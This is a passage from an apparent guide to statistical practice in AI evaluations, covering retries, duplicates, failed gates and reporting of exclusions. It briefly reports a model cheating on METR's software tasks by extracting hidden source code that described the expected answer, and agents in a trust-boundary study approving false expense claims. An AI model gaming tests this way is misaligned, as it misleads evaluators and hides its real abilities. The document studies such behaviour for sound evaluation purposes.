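Sometimes a run finishes on time and in the right format, but the model cheated to get its score. The research organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

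| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model completes tasks by permitted means, given its tendency to cheat. This can understate its ability, because a model that cheated might have completed the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model satisfies the scorer by any means, including finding faults in the test.

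Exclusion assumes that the model would have done equally well on the tasks where it cheated as on similar ones where it didn't. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which explains the upper limit of 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

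Most readers want to know what the model could do if cheating were impossible, which is a hypothetical quantity in the sense of the ICH guideline. No rule for scoring the existing runs can determine this, so the evaluator would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. Until then, a standard rule fixed in advance at least prevents anyone from choosing between the 11-hour and 270-hour results after seeing both.

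### Duplicates and selective retries

A common rule is to drop every duplicated unit, as Singh did. This is safe if the duplication was accidental, for example because a script sent some requests twice.

It fails badly if the scores caused the duplicates. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and the script retries every failure once. The model solves about 50 problems at the first attempt, and these have one record each. The other 50 have two records each, and the model solves about 25 of them at the second attempt. The middle column of the table gives the accuracy an evaluator would calculate under each rule.

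| Rule for problems with two attempts | Every problem has a 50% chance | Half are always solved, half never |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the problem | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the best attempt | 75% | 50% |
| Keep the last attempt | 75% | 50% |
| Average the two attempts | 62.5% | 50% |
| Pool all 150 records | 50% | 33% |
| Keep the first attempt | 50% | 50% |

Dropping the duplicated problems removes every failure. Averaging is also wrong because only failures are retried, so the averages can only go up. Pooling all the records gives the right answer when every problem is equally hard, but it fails when difficulty varies because the hard problems get twice the weight, as the last column shows. Only the first attempt gives 50% in both cases, because the outcome didn't affect whether that attempt took place.

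Retries can bias even a matched comparison. If only prompt A's failures get a retry and the evaluator keeps the best attempt, two equally good prompts with 50% accuracy will appear 25 points apart. If both prompts get retries and the evaluator drops every problem with duplicate results, only the problems that both prompts solved on the first attempt remain, so any real difference disappears.

Under the "keep the first attempt" rule, the first attempt is the first call that reaches the model. As in *EnvOS*, a call that the provider rejected before the model received the problem does not count.

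Common tools make selective retries easy. LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, describes a workflow that leaves runs that end in an error out of the log and then reruns only the unsuccessful examples. The workflow is intended for rate limits and network faults, and it is reasonable for those. But if an agent's own bug caused the crash, the rerun gives the agent a second chance, and without a log of the original errors nobody can tell whether that happened.

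Inspect can also retry a task after an error, but it keeps the original errors with the result. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that retries can cause "distribution shift". If an agent crashes mainly on one type of task, or mainly when it has chosen a bad approach, the completed runs are no longer typical of what the agent does. Retrying after any error carries the most risk, so retries are most useful when limited to a list of specific provider errors.

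Refusals raise the same issue. Inspect lets evaluators treat a model's refusal as an error, and UK AISI describes a separate setting that retries refusals. Retrying may be appropriate in a test of maximum capability, because the evaluator wants to know what the model can do when it cooperates. In a safety test, the evaluator is often measuring the refusal itself, so retrying until the model complies would make it look as if the model always complies.

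Keeping the best attempt is legitimate if the evaluator plans it and every system gets the same number of tries. Chen and colleagues compared three models that controlled the robot through a simpler set of tools, using Pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The strongest model solved 92 of 130 tasks at the first attempt and 117 within five, while the weakest solved 21 and 62. Both measures are useful, but comparing one model's first attempt with another's best of five would be unfair. Each model stopped after its first success on a task, so nobody can calculate the average success rate over all five attempts from these runs.

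### When averaging is right

Unit P04 in the ledger scored 0.5 under prompt A and 1 under prompt B, so it doesn't fit the two-by-two table. Rounding 0.5 up makes the pair a tie, and rounding it down makes it a win for B, so the evaluator's choice of rounding would decide the result.

McNemar's test, in which every discordant pair adds 1 to the variance, can't take it either. A difference of 0.5 moves the gap between the prompts by half a step and adds only a quarter to its variance. If d is the difference between the two scores on one unit, a more general version of the statistic is

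(Σd)² / Σd²

When every d is −1, 0 or 1, this is McNemar's formula again, because Σd is b − c and Σd² is b + c. It also accepts fractions, so it can handle the 0.5. But no formula can remove the bias described above if the 0.5 came from averaging a failed first attempt with a second that was run only because the first failed.

Averages are right when the evaluator plans the same number of repeats for every unit under every condition. The estimand is then the average chance of success per attempt, and the repeats make the estimate more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the method:

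1. Ask each question K times and take the mean score for that question.
2. In a comparison, subtract one condition's mean from the other's, which leaves one difference per question.
3. Calculate the standard error from the variance of those differences and the number of questions, n:

SE = √(Var(d) / n)

With one answer per question, this gives the 180 complete pairs a standard error of 3.7 points and a 95% interval from 1.1 to 15.6 points.

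Repeats help only up to a point, because they reduce the noise in the model's answers but not the luck in which questions the test contains. Miller splits the variance of a question's mean score into these two parts:

Var(score) = Var(difficulty) + (average noise per answer) / K

In Miller's example, scores are 0 or 1 and the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Differences in difficulty then contribute 1/12 to the variance, and noise contributes 1/6 on average. Asking every question twice removes a third of the total variance, asking four times removes half, and asking six times removes 56%. No number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds. After a few repeats, an evaluator usually gains more from new questions.

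Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. At temperature zero, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time can become one that it always gets right, which changes both the average score and how much scores vary between questions.

Each question must remain a single unit in the calculation. An evaluator who asks 200 questions five times has 1,000 answers, but treating them as 1,000 independent observations makes the standard error too small, by about 35% in Miller's example. If the model gave the same answer every time, the 1,000 answers would contain no more information than 200, and the standard error would be 55% too small.

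Related questions cause the same difficulty. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. To correct for this, the evaluator treats each passage as a *cluster* and adds up the deviations from the mean within each cluster before squaring them. Questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together then count as partly the same observation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this to comparisons of more than two language models, using a statistical model that assumes questions are equally correlated within every cluster. That assumption will be off if some passages have near-identical questions and others don't.

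Another option is to estimate the error by resampling. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks each question in several wordings and resamples whole questions, with all their wordings, rather than single answers. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, which would make many published differences between models less certain than they look.

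None of these formulas is reliable with very few questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that standard errors of this kind are adequate for thousands of questions but not for fewer than a few hundred. The word-problem comparison is around that limit. For single binary answers, the exact version of McNemar's test avoids the normal approximation.

Some of a problem's planned repeats may also be missing. If three of five answers arrive and two are right, the mean score is 67% over the answers received or 40% over the answers planned. As with a single attempt, which one to use depends on why the answers are missing. It is better to repeat lost calls until there are five answers, while timeouts under the stated budget count as zeros.

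### Settling the ledger

The evaluator can now decide what to do with each damaged unit in the ledger. P02 accidentally got two answers under prompt A and none under prompt B. This happened before any scoring, so the evaluator keeps the first answer under A and runs the missing call under B. For P03, the model received prompt A both times, so its second answer is not evidence about prompt B, even though it is correct. The evaluator runs the problem again with prompt B, or leaves the pair out if that is no longer possible.

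How to score P04 depends on where the 0.5 came from. If the scorer gave partial credit, the evaluator applies the frozen contract to the saved output and gets a 0 or a 1. If someone averaged two attempts that the plan didn't allow, the first attempt counts. The model delivered an answer in all three cases, so it would be a mistake to count the damaged records as failures, as one would if the model had run out of time.

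## What follows when a whole run or model fails a gate

A failed study gate removes a whole run or model from the analysis, whereas the evaluator could repair the damaged problems in the ledger one at a time. Suppose the evaluator planned to abandon the comparison of the two prompts if more than 5% of calls failed, and then 12% failed. The evaluator still has to report something, but "we found no difference between the prompts" would be wrong.

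### Four verdicts that are easy to confuse

A study that doesn't support its hypothesis can end in several ways. In these examples, the evaluator decided in advance that a difference of less than 5 points between the prompts is too small to matter.

| Verdict | Example | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | The script sent prompt A under both conditions | Nothing, because the run never compared the prompts |
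| Undecidable or on hold | The scorer failed its audit and nobody has repaired it | Nothing yet |
| Valid but inconclusive | The difference is 2 points, with an interval from −6 to 10 | Either prompt could be better by a margin that matters |
| Valid and negative | The difference is 1 point, with an interval from −2 to 4 | Any difference is probably too small to matter |

A verdict is on hold if somebody can still supply what is missing, and undecidable if the existing data can't settle it.

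A failed gate counts against a hypothesis only if the gate is more likely to fail when the hypothesis is false. A provider's outage is equally likely whichever prompt is better, so it isn't evidence for either one. Zhu and Zhang's two campaigns, which stopped when the judge failed, likewise leave open whether a model can predict the outcome of a partial solution. If prompt A's long answers had caused the failed calls, the failure would be evidence about prompt A's reliability but not its accuracy.

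A gate in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* kept a probe's failure to find an intermediate value from looking like evidence that the model hadn't computed one. The researcher trained the probe on the model's internal state at the end of the question. As a check, a probe of the same kind had to read a digit that appeared in the question itself. It was right 40.8% of the time, exactly the score for always guessing the most common digit, so the researcher classed the search for the intermediate value as unscorable. A later experiment used sets of prompts that differed in a single digit. At the same position, a probe trained on those differences read the digit with 92% to 97% accuracy in one model, so a standard probe can miss a digit that is present.

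The same paper gives separate verdicts on whether a model uses a value. The researcher replaces the part of the model's internal state that seems to hold the value with the same part from another problem, and counts how often the answer changes to match. "Used" requires a gain of at least 10 percentage points over a random replacement, with an interval above zero. "Not used" requires an upper bound below 2 points. Anything in between is "unclear". If replacing the whole state has no effect either, the test is unscorable.

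These rules can still give a false negative. In one small model, a strict version of the test returned "not used", although a less restrictive version changed the answer in 97% of pairs. The strict version first removes whatever overlaps with the copied inputs, and here it also removed more than half of the value. An evaluator therefore needs evidence that the test could have found an effect of the relevant size before reporting a negative verdict.

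### Rules for a rerun

Rerunning a study after a failed gate is safe only if the gate alone triggers the rerun. Almost every run has some small fault, and an evaluator who can see the result first can use that fault to justify a rerun. Suppose a study compares two equally good prompts, and the evaluator calls a fault serious only when the result isn't significant. With a 5% false positive rate per run, allowing one independent rerun raises the overall chance of a false positive to nearly 10%, and allowing two raises it to 14%.

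A rerun rule should therefore specify which failures permit a rerun, how many reruns are allowed, what may change between runs and which run counts. The plan for Panossian's study of theory descriptions had a strict rule, under which any new attempt needs a new version of the study, a new registration and full disclosure of the failed run.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* shows what can happen without a complete rule. The researcher wanted to validate a test on models where the right answer was known. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote the required value correctly in 78% of prompts, just short of the gate's 80% threshold. The researcher next tried Qwen2.5-3B, which failed an accuracy pilot, and then Mistral-7B, which passed the gate and gave the expected result. This result raised the verdict on the test from "partial" to "valid".

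The substitution was fairly safe because the formula and its threshold were already frozen, and the test's outcome can't be inferred from a model's accuracy on the task. But the researcher chose the replacement after seeing the first results, and a list of substitutes written in advance would have removed that choice.

### The trust-boundary study

Zhu and colleagues studied agents that can take protected actions, such as paying an expense claim. In a typical task, an agent receives a message saying that a $100 expense was approved. The agent can't see the official record, which may contradict the message. The payment tool checks only whether enough authorised people have signed. Attackers who control enough signers can therefore get valid signatures for a false claim.

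One experiment tested whether a model acts on a false claim only when the signatures are sufficient. All 960 treatment calls went to Llama 4 Maverick because Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super had failed the behavioural controls. In an earlier experiment on much the same question, only Claude and Nemotron had qualified. The table shows the share of false claims on which each model asked for the protected action.

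| Model and signing rule | Too few compromised signers | Just enough |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, one signer | 0% | 40.0% |
| Claude, two required signers | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude, any two of three | 0% | 3.3% |
| Nemotron, one signer | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Nemotron, two required signers | 50.0% to 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron, any two of three | 40.0% to 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Llama, all three rules (later experiment) | 0% | 100% |

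Signatures appeared to work like a switch in the Llama experiment, but neither of the other models behaved that way. The two experiments used different tasks and procedures, and no model qualified for both, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

Llama's 0% doesn't show general caution either. In the group's other experiments, Llama asked for the protected action on 98.3% of unsigned false claims and in 54.2% of false cases with invalid authorisation. The tool blocked every invalid authorisation, but that doesn't show that Llama was cautious.

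Claude and Nemotron failed the controls in the later experiment, so it gives no estimate for either model. Their failure doesn't show that they are insecure or that signatures have no effect on them. The paper covers four models, but the experiments on message routes and on the tool's checks were the only ones for which all four qualified. Three qualified for an experiment on source identity. Readers therefore need the list of models for each experiment, which Zhu and colleagues provide.

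The experiment excluded because of malformed messages between agents was meant to test the whole chain at once, from the first message to the final action. The original check on the last step couldn't reliably detect this fault, because an agent that receives a malformed message can still return a correctly formatted decision. Because the experiment is invalid, the paper has no confirmatory evidence about the chain as a whole.

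Keeping only the chains in which every message was well formed would have selected chains by how the agents behaved. A company that wants to know how often the whole system works would need to count malformed messages as failures, but it would be estimating a different quantity.

Researchers can also hide an unwelcome result if they audit only that experiment after the run. The remedy is to apply the new check to every experiment with intermediate agents. Zhu and colleagues now list valid intermediate messages as a condition for analysing any such experiment.

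### Twelve gates out of thirteen

Panossian had two models write 320 small programs from descriptions of psychological theories, to see whether the format of a description affects how similar the programs are. An evaluation program then ran each one on fixed test inputs, once in normal order and once in reverse. In the study's second stage, three of the 640 runs timed out and Panossian repeated them. Repeating them violated the single-attempt gate, the only one of the 13 gates to fail.

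Panossian argues that the repeats couldn't have affected the data, and the evidence for this is good. No language model took part in these runs, so repeating one with the same program and inputs should always give the same output. The normal and reverse runs agreed byte for byte in all 320 cases, and the hashes of all 1,280 files from the stage also matched. Repeating one of the original calls to the models, however, could have produced a different program. The plan prohibited such repeats, and Panossian reports that there were none.

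The argument that the stage still counts as valid is weaker, because the registered rule made no exception for harmless failures. The paper is also inconsistent about the failed gate. One passage identifies it as a condition whose failure would invalidate a run under the plan, while another says that all such conditions were met. The first stage's analysis has independent timestamps, but the second stage's repaired analysis doesn't, so outsiders have to take more on trust.

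The data are almost certainly sound, but the stage is invalid under the registered rule. It would be best to report both facts and label the result as conditional on accepting the repair. The label matters because the plan also fixed the wording for each verdict. Panossian could draw no confirmatory conclusion from an invalid run, whereas "not supported" implies that the stage was a completed test and the hypothesis failed it. The combined hypothesis fails either way, because it required both stages to succeed and the first was valid but did not succeed.

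Even for the first stage, "not supported" is better described as "valid but inconclusive" than as negative in the sense of the table of verdicts. Support required all 27 criteria to pass in two versions of the analysis, so a real but modest effect could easily have failed to qualify. Panossian also had no positive control (a case with a known effect that the study should detect), so nobody knows how small an effect it could have found.

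For future studies, Panossian recommends registering a limited number of retries for infrastructure faults, with hashes to verify them.

### Gates that select models and items

The main objection to gates on a model's behaviour is that they select the models that suit the experiment. If a model must respond to approvals in the expected way before it can enter a study of approvals, the study will tend to find the expected response.

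Some evaluation questions are undefined unless a prerequisite is met. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* tests whether ten models apply a concept the same way when they write something and when they judge it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new version. If the model couldn't answer the original question, a wrong answer to the new one may show only that it doesn't know the subject. The researchers therefore score some tests only if the model got the original right. Other gates require a multiple-choice format and a single underlying concept that the model can name.

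Excluding units narrows the population that the results describe, and the remaining population can differ between models. Suppose two models each answer 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and both are consistent on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions that pass the gate | 50 | 50 |
| Hard questions that pass the gate | 40 | 0 |
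| Consistent answers | 45 + 20 = 65 | 45 |
| Reported consistency | 65/90 = 72% | 45/50 = 90% |

The weaker model looks more consistent only because the gate removed its hard questions. On the 50 questions where both models passed the gate, each gets 90%. That comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how the models compare on hard questions.

This could matter for the study's main finding that more consistent models also repeat more of a set of mistakes identified by doctors. The pattern appears between models, but within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on it (p = 0.66). Anything that differs between models could therefore contribute to the pattern, including which questions each one was eligible for. The researchers acknowledge that their gates can systematically drop harder items and that the scores apply only to eligible ones.

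The evaluators limited the damage by drawing the questions before running any model, so that every model started from the same set, and by logging questions that failed a gate as unscored instead of replacing them. Replacing failed questions would have kept the sample size constant and hidden how many questions each model had lost.

Whether a behavioural gate is justified depends on whether the evaluator could still calculate the result for a model that fails it. If a model can't name a concept, the evaluator can't test its consistency. But a model that never acts on any approval still has a rate of false actions, which is zero. In the experiment on source identity, Claude never chose the protected action, whether the claim was true or false. This shows little about how well Claude judges sources, but a company thinking of using it to handle payments would want to know. Zhu and colleagues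 could likewise have used only the output checks as a gate in their later experiment and reported the behavioural controls as results for all three models.

### What readers need to see

A report should show how many observations the evaluator planned, attempted, found valid and analysed under each condition. These numbers would differ if, for example, the evaluator also planned to test a second model on the 200 word problems but stopped after 60 calls because 19 had failed.

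| | First model, A | First model, B | Second model, A | Second model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Attempted | 200 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Valid | 200 | 180 | 21 | 20 |
| In the main analysis | 180 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Reason for exclusion | 20 had no partner under B | 20 had no answer | Run stopped by the 5% rule | Run stopped by the 5% rule |

If the second model were missing from the table, readers would think that the evaluator had planned to test only one. For the first model, the evaluator should also publish the result with the exclusions (8.3 points on the complete pairs) and without them (11.5 points if missing answers count as wrong). Publishing both is useful only when the excluded data still measure what the evaluation was meant to measure. If the script sent the wrong prompt, the report should give the number of calls but no estimate of the difference.

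Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, report exclusions in a helpful way. They studied scores that evaluators validate against a cheap label, such as whether a reply contains a refusal keyword. If the score and the label both depend on the first 50 characters of a reply, they can agree merely because they share the same text. In one case, the score separated replies with different keyword labels almost perfectly (0.985 on a scale where 0.5 is chance) but managed only 0.592 against judgements of the full replies. To investigate, Weon and Kang apply the keyword rule to the text that the score didn't use. They did this for 20 combinations of task and text length:

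| Outcome | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Undecided: fewer than ten cases of the behaviour | 4 |
| Undecided: too little text left outside the scored part | 5 |
| Undecided: more than half of the scores identical | 2 |
| Undecided: too imprecise to tell whether the score was at chance | 2 |
| No problem flagged | 5 |
| Caution | 1 |
| No evidence that the score tracks the real behaviour | 1 |

Readers can see that 13 of the 20 have no verdict, and why. Weon and Kang also publish some estimates next to the withheld verdicts. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts that models often refuse unnecessarily, the score did no better than chance when compared with the real behaviour (0.517, interval 0.490 to 0.544). This result would have received the worst verdict in the table, but 64.4% of the scores were identical, so they applied their gate and withheld the verdict. A reader who finds that gate too strict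 can still use the estimate.

The researchers added several of their safeguards after looking at early results, so the gates weren't all independent of the data. They disclose the order of events and give the verdicts with each safeguard removed. They also ran the frozen procedure once on a new case, where it returned no verdict because the estimate was too imprecise. This shows that the procedure can abstain on new data, but gives little evidence that its verdicts are right.

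Finally, readers need to know the status of each analysis. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* has a table that gives a status label for every outcome, including those of pilots and failed tests. One row records that the frozen code used a minimum accuracy of 90% from another study instead of the registered 50%. The model was right on 76% of the problems, so the wrong minimum would have rejected a valid study. The researcher corrected it after the first run and left the statistics unchanged. Because the registration contained the right number, readers can check that this was a correction and not a new rule.

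### Who should apply the gates

A program should apply every gate it can compute, and nobody should be able to erase the result. Panossian overrode the software's result in the paper but left the original records unedited, so readers can compare the two and decide which to accept.

When a gate needs human judgement, the people applying it shouldn't know which condition produced an output or how an exclusion would change the result. Panossian's scoring program calculated all the scores under neutral labels, and Panossian committed a hash of them before attaching the real labels. An evaluator could handle exclusions in the same way, by giving reviewers the disputed records without labels and freezing their decisions before calculating any difference between conditions.

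Reviewers can sometimes identify the condition even when the labels are hidden. Outputs under prompt A show working and outputs under prompt B don't, so any reviewer could tell them apart. In that case it helps to choose reviewers with no stake in the result, have two of them decide independently, and publish how often they disagreed. A small team could swap reviewing with another team, or release the raw outputs and the gate program so that outsiders can repeat the decisions.

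The evaluator can base a behavioural gate on separate control tasks and keep the main results hidden until the decision is final. Separate tasks don't remove selection bias if they test the same tendency as the main experiment. Once the exclusions are final, someone should compare the excluded records with the included ones. If most of the records excluded under prompt B were wrong answers, the gate has probably favoured prompt B. By then it is too late to change the gate, but the evaluator can report the imbalance next to the result.
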